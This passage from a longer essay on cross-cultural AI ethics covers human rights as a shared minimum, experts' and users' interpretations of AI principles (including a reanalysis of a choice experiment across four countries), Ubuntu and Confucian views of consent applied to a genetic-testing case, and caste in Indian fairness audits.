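Governments and international bodies have been less willing to give power to the people whom AI affects. Taylor and colleagues recommend using a 1964 American anti-poverty law as a model. It required "maximum feasible participation" by poor residents in running local programmes. People disagreed about what this meant until a 1967 amendment reserved at least a third of the seats on local boards for them. The OECD, Japanese and Chinese texts all call for wide participation, but none reserves seats for the people whom AI affects.

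### Human rights as a shared minimum

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) start from much the same complaint in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* and end by defending universal values. They describe research on AI ethics as mostly Western in its researchers, data and concerns. They call the result "value imposition", since one place's values shape systems that people elsewhere must use and have little chance to contest. But developers can't avoid the problem by leaving values out, because any attempt to make AI ethical builds in some values.

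Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore look for an overlapping consensus, a set of norms that people with different moral beliefs can all accept, even if their reasons differ. For example, a Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal could all oppose torture but disagree about why it is wrong.

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose human rights as a source of shared values for AI. They point out that the committee that drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. More countries contributed to the two treaties that followed in 1966, after many colonies had become independent. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite evidence of support for human rights in African, Islamic and Confucian thought, and note that indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters claimed these rights for themselves.

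The drafting history is weaker evidence than it looks. Most Africans still lived under colonial rule in 1948, and the UN had only four African members, one of which, South Africa, abstained in the final vote. Two of the most active drafters from outside the West, Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, had doctorates from Columbia and Harvard. But an Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, persuaded the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in the first article. Her change is an awkward example for critics who think "the human" has left people out, because a non-Western woman made the text cover more of those people.

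The later movements are better evidence, because people who claim a right against their own government, often at some risk, are presumably not just copying it from a foreign document.

Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that the language of rights may not capture every collective good, that other forms of life matter too, and that Western states have sometimes used human rights for political ends. They reply that rights are only a minimum. Against relativism, they cite the political scientist Jack Donnelly's argument that human rights have a "relative universality" because they are a response to threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. The argument fits AI fairly well, since police forces in very different countries can buy the same face recognition system.

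Human rights set a minimum, which leaves many hard cases open. The right to privacy implies that someone's consent counts on the Saudi family's shared ChatGPT account, but it doesn't settle whose. Appealing to human rights therefore works well against the claim that cultures share no values on which to base AI principles, but poorly against the claim that a particular law or consent form fits one culture best.

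### Cultural difference as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong (2020) considered the opposite danger, that governments and companies will appeal to local culture to escape an ethical demand. They might claim that local people lack the value in question, for instance that they do not care about privacy, or that the local culture holds a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Wong saw human rights as one possible response, but complained that people who apply them to AI had neglected cultural differences, which human rights theorists have long debated.

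An official in Togo could easily make such an excuse. They could quote the villagers who did not mind the government having their information, and present the mass collection of phone records as respect for Togolese culture. But the official would have to leave out that the villagers worried about relatives and neighbours, and that they were discussing a programme that gave people cash.

A government that wants to track its opponents can cite clauses in official texts that allow for national differences. China's Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and Resolution 63/15 allows for different national contexts and capacities. These clauses also have legitimate uses, since a country with few regulators cannot run a system as elaborate as the EU's.

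The wording does not distinguish the two, so it helps to look at who wants the exception and whether the people it would harm can object. Saudi women protested against the app that tracked them, which is a strong reason to doubt any cultural defence of it.

States can also agree on wording but disagree about what it requires. UNESCO's text rules out using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and China adopted it with the other members despite running one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Chinese officials would presumably deny that the text forbids their kind of system. European governments made a similar exception more openly by excluding national security from the AI Act.

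Still, governments from every region negotiated the UNESCO recommendation, so it would be wrong to treat these agreements as Western texts that other countries merely signed. Resolution 63/15 covers endangered cultural diversity and technology transfer, which the OECD's text does not mention. None of the OECD's 38 members is African, so this difference is roughly what we would expect if a body's membership affects what it writes. The difference supports the critics' view that authorship matters and suggests that wider negotiation can change the content.

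Governments do not speak for all their citizens, however, so a country can have a seat in an international body while its minorities and dissidents go unrepresented. During the Arab Spring, protesters often shared a culture with the rulers they opposed, and it was the protesters who appealed to human rights.

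## What experts and users in different countries say about the principles

Researchers have begun to ask people directly what they take a principle to mean and how much they care about it, since the official texts they live under can't show this. Oguine and colleagues let 14 experts define some of the principles for themselves. This method can turn up a meaning that no drafter thought of, but it can't show how common that meaning is. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, fixed the definitions in advance and measured how much weight 829 ordinary users gave each principle.

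### Experts' definitions and the "translation gap"

Oguine and colleagues wanted to interview people who worked on AI and knew a particular culture well. They identified 62 candidates, and 14 completed a 45- to 60-minute Zoom interview. The interviewees had to define five values: bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy.

Among the principles, the experts' view of privacy differed most from the usual definition. They described it as something families and communities work out together, with the whole group's reputation in mind. They said people share information because they know and trust whoever is asking, and that formal consent procedures matter much less. One expert complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual".

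On transparency, the experts cared more about being able to question a decision and trace its source than about technical disclosure. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew whether it was going to rain, and became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could explain. Fairness, to the experts, meant that people could access a system, appear in its data and have some say in its design, not just that existing users got equal results. For explicability, they wanted explanations in local languages that drew on everyday experience. One remarked that AI systems give very confident answers and "the only way to know is if you already knew the answer".

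The experts also named values that weren't on the list, such as respect, community and collective well-being.

Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between a universal principle's intended meaning and how people in a particular place interpret it. They argue that these gaps have practical effects. One expert said that technology companies enforce their own rules on nudity in a country where both the customs and the law are different. The experts did not reject the standard principles, so if Oguine and colleagues are right, getting more countries to endorse the same list would not close these gaps.

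Some of these gaps look smaller when we compare the experts' definitions with the guidelines. Jobin and colleagues counted "accessibility" and "access and distribution" as part of justice and fairness, and Floridi and Cowls made accountability one half of explicability. So an expert who says that fairness requires access is disagreeing with a narrow technical reading of fairness, as many Western drafters would. The complaint about overconfident answers could come from a user anywhere. Privacy is the most likely to be a real gap, as the Saudi family's shared ChatGPT account suggests.

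It is also hard to say how far the experts' interpretations depart from the intended meanings. The experts were responding to the names of values, not to the wording of any particular guideline, and these words mean different things in different guidelines.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude about culture. Oguine and colleagues recruited partly by convenience, through email and social media. Three of the 14 experts came from Bangladesh and two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, compared with one each from France and the United States. Five of the experts specialised in human-computer interaction or human-centred AI, fields where criticism of universal principles is already familiar.

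Readers can't reliably match the quotations to countries either. A remark about Māori families, "we talk about us, rather than I", is attributed to a participant whom the paper's table lists under Bangladesh. Oguine and colleagues say their findings are not representative of the cultures involved, and they recommend further work with non-experts.

### How the choice experiment works

If a survey asks people separately whether privacy, fairness and safety matter, most will say yes each time. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), a German study of seven principles, gives this as a reason for making people choose between imperfect combinations. Carroll and colleagues did so with a discrete choice experiment, a method from econometrics and marketing. People choose repeatedly between options with different features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature counts.

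The participants were 246 people in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each imagined that an AI system was helping with their medical treatment, assessing their application for a bank loan, or teaching them. They then made 11 choices, each between two AI systems. Each system had four principles, drawn at random from the 11 that Jobin and colleagues had found in guidelines, and each principle came with two or three short promises from the designers. Under privacy, for example, they promised that user data would be secure. Under solidarity, they promised to support social cohesion and respect workers' rights.

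Carroll and colleagues analysed the choices with a logit model, which turns the appeal of two options into a probability of choosing one of them. If V is the total appeal of a system, the chance that someone picks system A over system B is:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

Each principle has a coefficient, and V is the sum of the coefficients for a system's four principles, ignoring any tendency to pick the option on one side of the screen. The software finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Carroll and colleagues set solidarity, the least popular principle, at zero and measured the others against it. Privacy had the highest coefficient (0.2258), followed by justice and fairness (0.1755) and transparency (0.1553). The coefficient for freedom and autonomy was only 0.0489, and sustainability's was not significantly higher than solidarity's.

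People have preferences among the principles, but on average they are mild, which is easier to see when these numbers are converted to probabilities. If two systems have the same four principles, the chance of choosing either is 50%. Replacing solidarity with privacy in one of them raises its V by 0.2258, which under the formula raises its chance of being chosen to about 56%. Even a system with the four most popular principles would be chosen over one with the four least popular only about 64% of the time.

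The same swap, using the separate coefficients for each country, gives about 60% in Australia, 56% in Germany and 52% in China.

People's priorities also depended on the situation. They gave non-maleficence more weight when they imagined medical treatment and less when they imagined applying for a loan, where justice and fairness came first. For non-maleficence, the difference between the medical and financial situations was larger than the difference between Germany and China.

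### Different values or noisier choices

Carroll and colleagues interpret the Chinese results as showing that Chinese users, for cultural reasons, give less priority to privacy and non-maleficence. That could be right, but there may be another explanation, because most of the Chinese coefficients are smaller than the German ones, including those for principles not usually seen as particularly Western.

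A logit coefficient combines how much people care about something with how consistently they choose. If one group guesses more often than another, all its coefficients shrink towards zero, even if both groups have the same preferences. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates this with 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers who had identical preferences about cancer treatment but differed in consistency. The evidence that side effects mattered was strong for the patients but marginal for the caregivers, so a researcher who compared the raw results might have concluded that caregivers cared less about side effects.

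The problem is common in real data. Wright, Vass, Sim and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, found 278 health studies that compared groups. Very few checked for differences in how consistently people chose, but 65% of those that did found them.

A rough way to apply this to Carroll and colleagues' results is to halve every German coefficient and see how close the result comes to the Chinese ones:

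| Principle | Germany | Germany, halved | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Transparency | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Responsibility | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Trust | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Dignity | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Beneficence | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
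| Freedom and autonomy | 0.02 | 0.01 | -0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sustainability | -0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Solidarity | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.01 | -0.04 |

Each Chinese figure is within two standard errors of the halved German figure, which is about what we would expect if the two groups had the same priorities and the Chinese participants chose less consistently. The data therefore give little support to the claim that Chinese users rank the principles differently from German users. Their priorities may still differ, because with 205 Chinese participants, sampling error could easily mask a real difference.

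A formal test by Carroll and colleagues showed that the four countries differed in preferences, consistency or both, but it could not show which. They could have gone further by letting consistency vary by country and then checking whether preferences still differed. *Patient preferences do matter*, a choice experiment with breast cancer patients in six European countries, estimated consistency by country and found that only Ireland's differed from Poland's, the comparison country.

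The significance tests for China seem to compare it only with Germany. Carroll and colleagues describe the Chinese figures as differences from the overall average, but for all 11 principles the reported difference equals the gap between China and Germany, allowing for rounding.

Recruitment is one possible source of noise, because the Chinese participants came from an online panel called Credamo and everyone else came from another called Prolific. Inattention seems an unlikely explanation. *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which used Credamo among other panels, found that 89.9% of Chinese participants and 89.4% of Americans passed one kind of attention check. The panels may differ in other ways. According to *using credamo*, an account by researchers who used the panel's sampling service, Credamo's staff exclude questions they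 consider politically sensitive. They evidently didn't exclude Carroll and colleagues' promise that "freedom of expression is respected", but Chinese participants may have been wary of choosing it.

Translation may also have affected the answers. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence means roughly "no malice", which is about intentions, whereas the English term is about avoiding harm. The heading for autonomy uses a word that usually means self-government, as in the official names of Tibet and Xinjiang as autonomous regions. The Chinese figures fall furthest below the halved German ones on these two principles. This may be a coincidence, because the promises under each heading stay much closer to the English. *Online Platforms Provide Access to Valid Eastern Samples* also reports that different translations had little effect on Chinese participants' answers, though it calls this evidence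 tentative.

The results don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western either. Australian and German participants differed slightly more on non-maleficence than German and Chinese participants did, and on privacy the two gaps were nearly equal. Chinese participants also didn't give solidarity more weight than the others did, although we would expect them to from the contrast between individualists and collectivists.

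That last result is weaker than it looks because Carroll and colleagues asked people about choosing an AI system for their own medical treatment. Someone making that choice has reason to care about their own data and safety, but less reason to think about the rights of the workers who built the system. The same person might vote for a law that protects those workers. Asking people as individual consumers is likely to undervalue principles that mostly benefit others, so it is a poor test of whether a society is collectivist.

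Carroll and colleagues also took their 11 principles from a sample of guidelines in which Western countries were heavily over-represented. Participants could give a principle little weight, but they couldn't add respect or community, as Oguine and colleagues' experts did, or say that privacy belongs to a family. The experiment can therefore show whether people prioritise the standard principles differently, but not whether the list is missing something.

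### Four types of user

Carroll and colleagues also tried ignoring nationality and sorting people by their choices alone. They got the best results with four types:

- 47% were "ethically disengaged" and gave almost no weight to any principle except responsibility.
- 32% were "balanced moderates", who valued everything somewhat more than solidarity, and justice and fairness most of all.
- 13% were "privacy-centric". Replacing solidarity with privacy would raise their chance of choosing a system from 50% to about 83%.
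- 8% were "safety conscious". For them, replacing solidarity with non-maleficence would raise it to about 89%.

The mild averages therefore conceal a minority with strong preferences and a large group with hardly any.

This model fits the choices better than the one with country and situation effects, and it uses fewer parameters. Carroll and colleagues chose the number of types using the BIC, a score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, so lower is better. The model with four types scores 12,148. A basic model that treats everyone alike scores 12,403, and adding country and situation effects worsens that to 12,660. The country model does better on other measures, including a standard significance test, so it would be wrong to say that nationality had no effect. Even so, a person's type accounts for their choices much better than which of the four countries they live in.

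The mix of types varied by country. Carroll and colleagues' estimates imply that about 64% of the Chinese participants were disengaged, compared with 50% of the Americans, 40% of the Germans and 35% of the Australians. The share of balanced moderates was similar in all four countries, at 26% to 30%. Age, gender, attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of AI made no significant difference.

The meaning of disengagement is less clear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that disengaged participants may trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about the details. They infer that regulation, certification and legal liability might suit this group best. One expert in Oguine and colleagues' study gave a simpler explanation for local users' lack of interest in how a system worked: "it's convenient for them". Some participants in Carroll and colleagues' survey may also have answered at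 random to get the money, which would have placed them in the disengaged group too.

The evidence that the group cares about responsibility is weak. The coefficient for responsibility was 0.10, meaning that promising it raised the chance of choosing a system from 50% to between 52% and 53%. The promise was also unusually concrete, since developers would accept legal liability for any malfunction, while the promises for other principles were often as vague as "privacy rights a core design principle". People may have preferred the offer that seemed most enforceable. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that all the choices were hypothetical, and that people who say they value privacy often use services that put it at risk.

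### Differences within and between countries

Broader research on values also finds that people in the same country differ a great deal. According to the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), three researchers combined 558 earlier surveys of cultural values and found that differences between countries explained only 16% to 21% of the variation. The rest was within countries.

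*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* comes closer to the idea of a translation gap because it examines what values mean to people, not only how important they are. The researchers asked people in different countries for examples of particular values, and most of the examples varied more within countries than between them. In a second study, participants could usually tell which value an example from another country was meant to illustrate. If AI principles work the same way, most translation gaps may be between people in the same country. But they may well work differently, because AI principles are more technical than ordinary values and many people have never had to think about them.

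Nationality still makes some difference. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared groups by gender, age, education, income, religion and country. It found that the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93% on average, but that countries were less alike than the other kinds of group. The overlap was smallest for moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters, which fits the expert's complaint about nudity rules better than it fits a dispute about transparency.

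A small average difference between countries can also matter politically. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another want a family to share control of its data, the two populations are very similar, but a majority vote would give them opposite laws. National averages are therefore a reasonable guide to what a legislature might do, but a poor guide to what a particular user wants. Comparisons between a language model's answers and a country's average survey answers have the same limitation.

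*Worldwide divergence of values* reports that countries' values have been moving apart, while disagreement within countries has risen in some and fallen in others, with no general trend. If this continues, nationality will predict people's values better than it did when researchers carried out most of those 558 surveys.

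## Autonomy and the person in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics

In AI ethics, respecting autonomy usually means making sure that each user understands what a system does, agrees to it and can opt out later. This assumes that the decision mostly concerns one person, who can make it alone. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, trace the assumption to a mainly liberal idea of autonomy as "rational self-determination". They argue that the principle therefore misses many of the ways AI can violate people's autonomy, as well as harms that stem from colonisation. An article in The Conversation reports that critics in bioethics similarly think the principle neglects communitarian values common in Africa.

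The complaint that the autonomy principle is individualist fits consent forms and user accounts better than it fits the principle's wording. Floridi and Cowls were mostly concerned with which decisions people should hand over to machines, and a family or village can take a decision back from a machine just as an individual can. Companies and legislatures introduce the individualist reading when they turn the principle into an account with one user or a form with one signature.

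### Ubuntu: becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is an ethical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, best known in the south of the continent. People often sum it up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020).

According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi starts from the claim that Western philosophers made rationality the mark of a person. In Ubuntu, someone becomes a person through how they treat others, and the process never ends. People can lose personhood by damaging social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it. Mhlambi cites a phrase meaning "not a person" for someone who harms the community in this way, though the offender is still biologically human.

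If people become persons through their relationships, then damaging those relationships also harms the people in them. One of Mhlambi's examples is predictive policing, in which software uses data about past behaviour to estimate who may commit a crime. The police then treat a person as a set of data points, separate from family and neighbours, and Mhlambi thinks this weakens both the individual and the community. A liberal critic would more likely object that the software is inaccurate or that nobody agreed to the surveillance, but Mhlambi's objection would remain even if both problems were fixed.

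Leaving a violent husband also breaks a relationship, so the argument needs a way to tell good relationships from bad ones. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz offered a way to do this in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011). He values relationships that combine identity, in which people think of themselves as "we" and cooperate on shared projects, with solidarity, in which they help one another out of sympathy. A violent marriage has little of either, so ending it destroys little that Metz would value.

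### Confucian roles and harmony

*Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (Wong, 2011) outlines a Confucian ethics of technology. Wong describes the person as relational, developmental and virtue-based. People are born into relationships, starting with the family, and mature within them. They have the potential to become persons, but they must practise and can fail. In his account, a parent who gives a child too little love, care or guidance is "merely a beast".

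Confucian ethics resembles Ubuntu in many ways, but it puts more weight on particular roles. Confucians traditionally name five relationships: parent and child, siblings, husband and wife, ruler and minister, and friends. Each role has its own duties, so working out what someone should do begins with whose daughter, brother or friend they are.

Confucian ethics aims for harmony, which is different from agreement. Wong quotes a line from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in which the petty person agrees but does not harmonise. Confucian writers compare harmony to cooking, where the ingredients stay different and the dish fails if one of them overpowers the rest. Harmony therefore needs differences and rules out domination. Wong also calls it a distortion to say that Confucians put the community before the individual, because they draw no sharp line between the two.

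Wong would judge a technology partly by whether it helps people fulfil their roles. His examples include a telepresence robot that helps someone be a grandparent from a distance. The judgement is never final because roles and circumstances change, a point he returned to in *Dao, Harmony, and Personhood* (2021). This need for reassessment is hard to reconcile with a consent form that someone signs once and never sees again.

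### One DNA test, three answers

Suppose a woman sends a saliva sample to a company whose AI system estimates disease risk. The system finds a genetic variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. One of her parents almost certainly carries it too, and each of her siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it. Her sister would want to know, but her brother would not. The company also wants to use her data to train its system.

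The table applies the three accounts to her case. Mhlambi or Wong might not accept every detail.

| Account | Who must consent | What counts as a wrong | What a designer would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The woman, once she knows what the test may reveal about her relatives | Using her data without her agreement, or telling her brother his risk against his wishes | Separate consent for the test and for training, and an easy way to withdraw |
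| Ubuntu | The woman, after talking to her relatives, plus a body that represents everyone whose data the company pools | Damaging trust in the family or exploiting a community, even with her signature | Time for a family discussion, and shared oversight of the data |
| Confucian | The woman, after consulting the relatives to whom she has duties | Failing in a role, as a parent would by hiding the risk from a grown-up child | Help with telling relatives, and regular chances to revisit the decision |

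The liberal account protects the woman well, because nobody may test or use her DNA against her will. It is harder to apply to her brother. He is also an individual with a right to privacy, so they both have a claim on the same fact, but the form has room for only one signature. If the woman later withdraws and the company deletes her record, that won't help her brother if he has already heard the result.

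Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog essay on Ubuntu and AI, gives three reasons why individuals can't fully exercise data rights alone. Data about one person affects others, it yields knowledge only when combined with other people's data, and its use often reinforces inequality. The essay describes privacy as "relational integrity", which depends on collective responsibility and oversight. The second reason seems especially strong for AI. A system trained on thousands of users' genomes can estimate risk for people who never used the service, and the users' consent doesn't cover those people.

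"Group privacy" can refer to two interests. The brother has an individual interest in privacy because he belongs to a family. A village might have its own interest in not appearing in a company's records as a place with a high cancer risk, even if nobody could identify a single villager. Floridi, who co-wrote the five principles, has defended a right to privacy for groups as such, so the idea is also found in Western AI ethics.

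Group consent is difficult to organise. If every relative had a veto, the woman might never learn her own risk. If ten relatives decided independently and each had a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. A majority vote would let the family overrule the woman about her own body. A trusted institution could look after the data for everyone, as a tribal health organisation did for Māori patients in New Zealand, but most families don't have one.

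A designer could avoid some of these problems by separating the medical result from the training data. The woman would get her result at once, while the company would wait until the family had discussed it before training on her DNA. Mhlambi would probably accept the delay, having said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi on what AI can learn from Ubuntu ethics* (2020) that a process that seeks consensus "is always going to be slow" and that this is fine.

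A Confucian's advice might depend on a person's temperament. In a passage of the *Analects* that Wong quotes, two students ask whether to act on what they learn. Confucius tells the energetic Zilu to hold back, because his father and elder brothers are still alive, and tells the hesitant Ranyou to go ahead. By the same reasoning, a woman who rushes into things should talk to her family before the test, while one who is too timid to ask for it needs encouragement. The company's software could not easily distinguish between the two. Its designer can at least leave her duties as a sister to her, for example by having the software help her prepare for a difficult conversation instead of automatically alerting her sister.

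Phone designers have already made similar choices. In the South African community of Mankosi, many people gather around a single phone or tablet. DATACTIVE's *Alternative perspectives on relationality, people and technology during a pandemic* (2020) attributes this to Ubuntu as well as a shortage of devices. It argues that smartphones reflect the idea that people are persons before they have relationships. An app with a shared space for the group and a private one for each member might suit both Mankosi and the Saudi family better than a single login.

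### Claassen's focus groups in South Africa

For her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Being Human*, Claassen (2026) asked people in South Africa which values they associated with AI. She held focus groups with communities that practise Ubuntu and used a method called AI Value-Mapping. Participants identified the values they considered central, those they felt AI was disrupting, and those they thought were missing from current debates.

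They ranked human dignity first and said it underlies all the other values. Privacy was also central. They found creativity, integrity and diversity missing or neglected. In a University of Twente news article about the thesis, one participant said, "Imagine that AI is getting rid of your identity."

Like the experts in Oguine and colleagues' study, Claassen argues that dominant accounts of privacy leave out an understanding based on duties and communal well-being. On this view, the woman with the DNA result has a duty to protect her family's privacy as well as a right to her own.

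The focus groups show what some people think AI ethics has neglected, but not whether Ubuntu explains their answers, because South Africans who don't practise it might say the same. Dignity is the first value named in South Africa's constitution and one of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines. One of Japan's three basic values includes diversity. Creativity and integrity seem to be the more original additions.

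Dignity ranked lower in Carroll and colleagues' choice experiment, but participants chose between two lists of promises, so they couldn't explain that one value supports all the others, as people in a discussion can.

### When a community silences its members

Giving families a say over data also gives power to whoever dominates the family. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whose work Afrika Techno Policy discusses, use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu. They point out that the mines and electronic waste sites on which AI depends often displace or harm women who farm and care for relatives. Appeals to communal harmony could easily make it harder for these women to complain. *Violence and Nonviolence* (2024) calls relational autonomy a double-edged sword, even though one of its central aims is to protect people from abusive relationships.

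The danger is greatest if dignity depends on a community's approval. *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming* quotes the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti's view that personhood is "not given simply because one is born of human seed". If only people who had achieved personhood had dignity, a community could deny dignity to anyone who defied its norms. Other accounts face the same problem. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, finds human dignity in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics but grounds it in a normative conception of personhood, and Claassen also bases dignity on personhood.

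Metz has a good reply. He grounds dignity in the capacity for community, not in success at it. A dissenter, a hermit and a murderer all have that capacity, so they all have dignity, and human rights protect it. A family that threatens the woman into hiding her result degrades her capacity to relate to others, even if it does so in the name of harmony. South Africa's Constitutional Court reached a compatible conclusion in 1995, when it struck down the death penalty for murder. The court held that even murderers keep their right to dignity, and several judges appealed to ubuntu.

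The reply is less convincing when applied to people who want to be left alone. If dignity rests on the capacity for community, that explains why nobody may torture a hermit, but it explains less clearly why the hermit has a right to stay away from others.

Wong answers that silencing someone is a failure of harmony. He distinguishes harmony from unprincipled compromise, which he thinks suppresses people's proper roles. This answer works against a father who knows he is bullying his daughter, but less well against one who sincerely believes that a father should decide about her medical data, because the dispute is then about what the role requires. Saudi officials could have made the same defence of the app that tracked women's travel, saying that it helped guardians fulfil their role.

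These replies show that neither tradition has to sacrifice dissenters, but they would not reliably protect dissenters in practice. A system designer would do better to supplement the woman's consent with her family's views than to replace it. Her relatives could ask for a discussion or object to the use of her data for training, but they could not make her take the test or stop her from seeing the result.

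### Is Ubuntu clear enough to guide AI?

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu can serve as an African ethics of AI. Scholars call it a worldview, a doctrine and a philosophy, and its meaning differs among the societies of southern Africa. The familiar saying about persons became its popular definition only in the early 1990s. Yilma also cites Matolino and Kwindingwi, who argue that industrialisation and modernity have displaced the setting in which people once lived by Ubuntu. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not.

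African governments have made little use of Ubuntu in AI policy. Yilma examined the national strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found ideas resembling Ubuntu only in Benin's, which lists "people, the planet" and solidarity among its key concepts without naming Ubuntu. Egypt instead announces in its charter on responsible AI that it was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's principles.

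Ubuntu has had more influence on UNESCO's recommendation. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of its drafters, says the group included the value of living in interconnected societies to reflect Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the 24 experts who prepared the text came from Africa. Yilma criticises the recommendation for not explaining what interconnectedness requires of anyone.

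Yilma is right that Ubuntu is not the ethics of a whole continent, and writers who present it as one repeat the mistake of treating "Africa" as a single culture. Yilma's evidence from national strategies is weaker, because it shows only that officials didn't use Ubuntu. They may have copied the OECD, which is what critics of dominant-culture bias complain about. Yilma also objects that solidarity and consensus may not be uniquely African, but these values can correct an individualist consent form even if people elsewhere hold them too.

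The charge that Ubuntu is vague is more serious. "Fairness" is vague too, but courts and regulators have spent decades deciding what it requires. Developers have little comparable guidance on Ubuntu. Afrika Techno Policy criticises many articles on AI for praising Ubuntu's care and harmony without showing how it would change a decision.

Some writers have tried to be more specific. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes a medical AI system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends an evidence-based treatment, but takes little account of the patient's family obligations and ability to follow the treatment. On an Ubuntu view, the recommendation must be accurate and also support the relationships that make care possible. A hospital could check this by asking patients and relatives whether they could carry out the plan. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) likewise propose principles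 that developers can build into their usual methods. They treat trust as a relationship that changes over time, whereas the EU's framework treats it as a property to be designed and evaluated.

### Relational autonomy in Western philosophy

Western philosophers have also criticised the idea of the isolated individual. Feminists in particular have argued that the standard idea of autonomy reflects men's experience and ignores how much people depend on one another. They developed relational autonomy, the view that people's relationships and social conditions shape their ability to govern their own lives. *Feminism and relational autonomy* uses this view to analyse the barriers to health care that indigenous women in Argentina face. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* lists relational autonomy as one of three basic conceptions of autonomy, along with agency (acting on one's own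 reasons) and authenticity (making choices that fit one's true self).

Mhlambi and Tiribelli draw on this work as well as on Ubuntu, so they are criticising one liberal strand of Western thought. Wong concedes that his contrast with "typical Western ethical theories" has many exceptions. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, goes further and rejects the idea that Ubuntu and Confucian ethics are closed systems that cannot be compared with others. Younas holds that ethical values often emerge through contact between cultures.

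The accounts still differ about the woman's DNA. Most feminist philosophers hold that her family's support or pressure helps determine whether her decision is autonomous, but that the decision is hers to make. A supporter of relational autonomy would therefore give her more time, better information and protection from bullying, and could stop there. On an Ubuntu or Confucian account, her relatives also have claims on her, whether or not she recognises those claims, so Mhlambi or Wong would probably add that she has a duty to talk to her sister.

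## Fairness in India and the question of caste

Developers usually check whether an AI system is fair by comparing how it treats different groups of people. They choose the groups, pick an outcome to compare (such as the share of loan applications approved), and decide how large a gap to tolerate. These seemingly technical choices depend on someone's judgement about which groups matter and what would put an injustice right.

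Many of those judgements come from the United States. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers mostly look for bias by race and gender, and borrow terms such as "disparate impact" from American law. A common threshold, the four-fifths rule, also comes from American regulators. It treats an employer's hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A bank in Mumbai has no obvious reason to adopt this rule, even if it is sensible.

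Fairness tests in India often leave out caste. Castes are hereditary groups, traditionally ranked and tied to particular occupations, and most people still marry within their own. Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", are at the bottom of the ranking. Indian law lists most of them as Scheduled Castes and most indigenous peoples, or Adivasis, as Scheduled Tribes. A third, larger category, Other Backward Classes, covers castes that are disadvantaged to a lesser degree.

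### A loan system that passes on gender

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank whose AI system approves or rejects loans. Half are women, and half of each sex come from an oppressed caste.

| | Dominant caste | Oppressed caste | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 175 of 250 approved | 75 of 250 approved | 50% |
| Men | 175 of 250 approved | 75 of 250 approved | 50% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% | |

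The gender gap is zero and the caste gap is 40 percentage points. An auditor who checks only gender would pass the system.

Deleting caste from the bank's records would not necessarily close the gap, because surnames, occupations, neighbourhoods and languages can reveal a person's caste. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested language models on members of India's parliament who hold seats reserved for Scheduled Caste candidates. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 98.8% of them correctly, but another model classified only about half correctly. These members are public figures, so a model may have remembered some of them. Names are also a poorer guide to caste in some places, such as Rajasthan, where the names of village council heads do not consistently indicate it.

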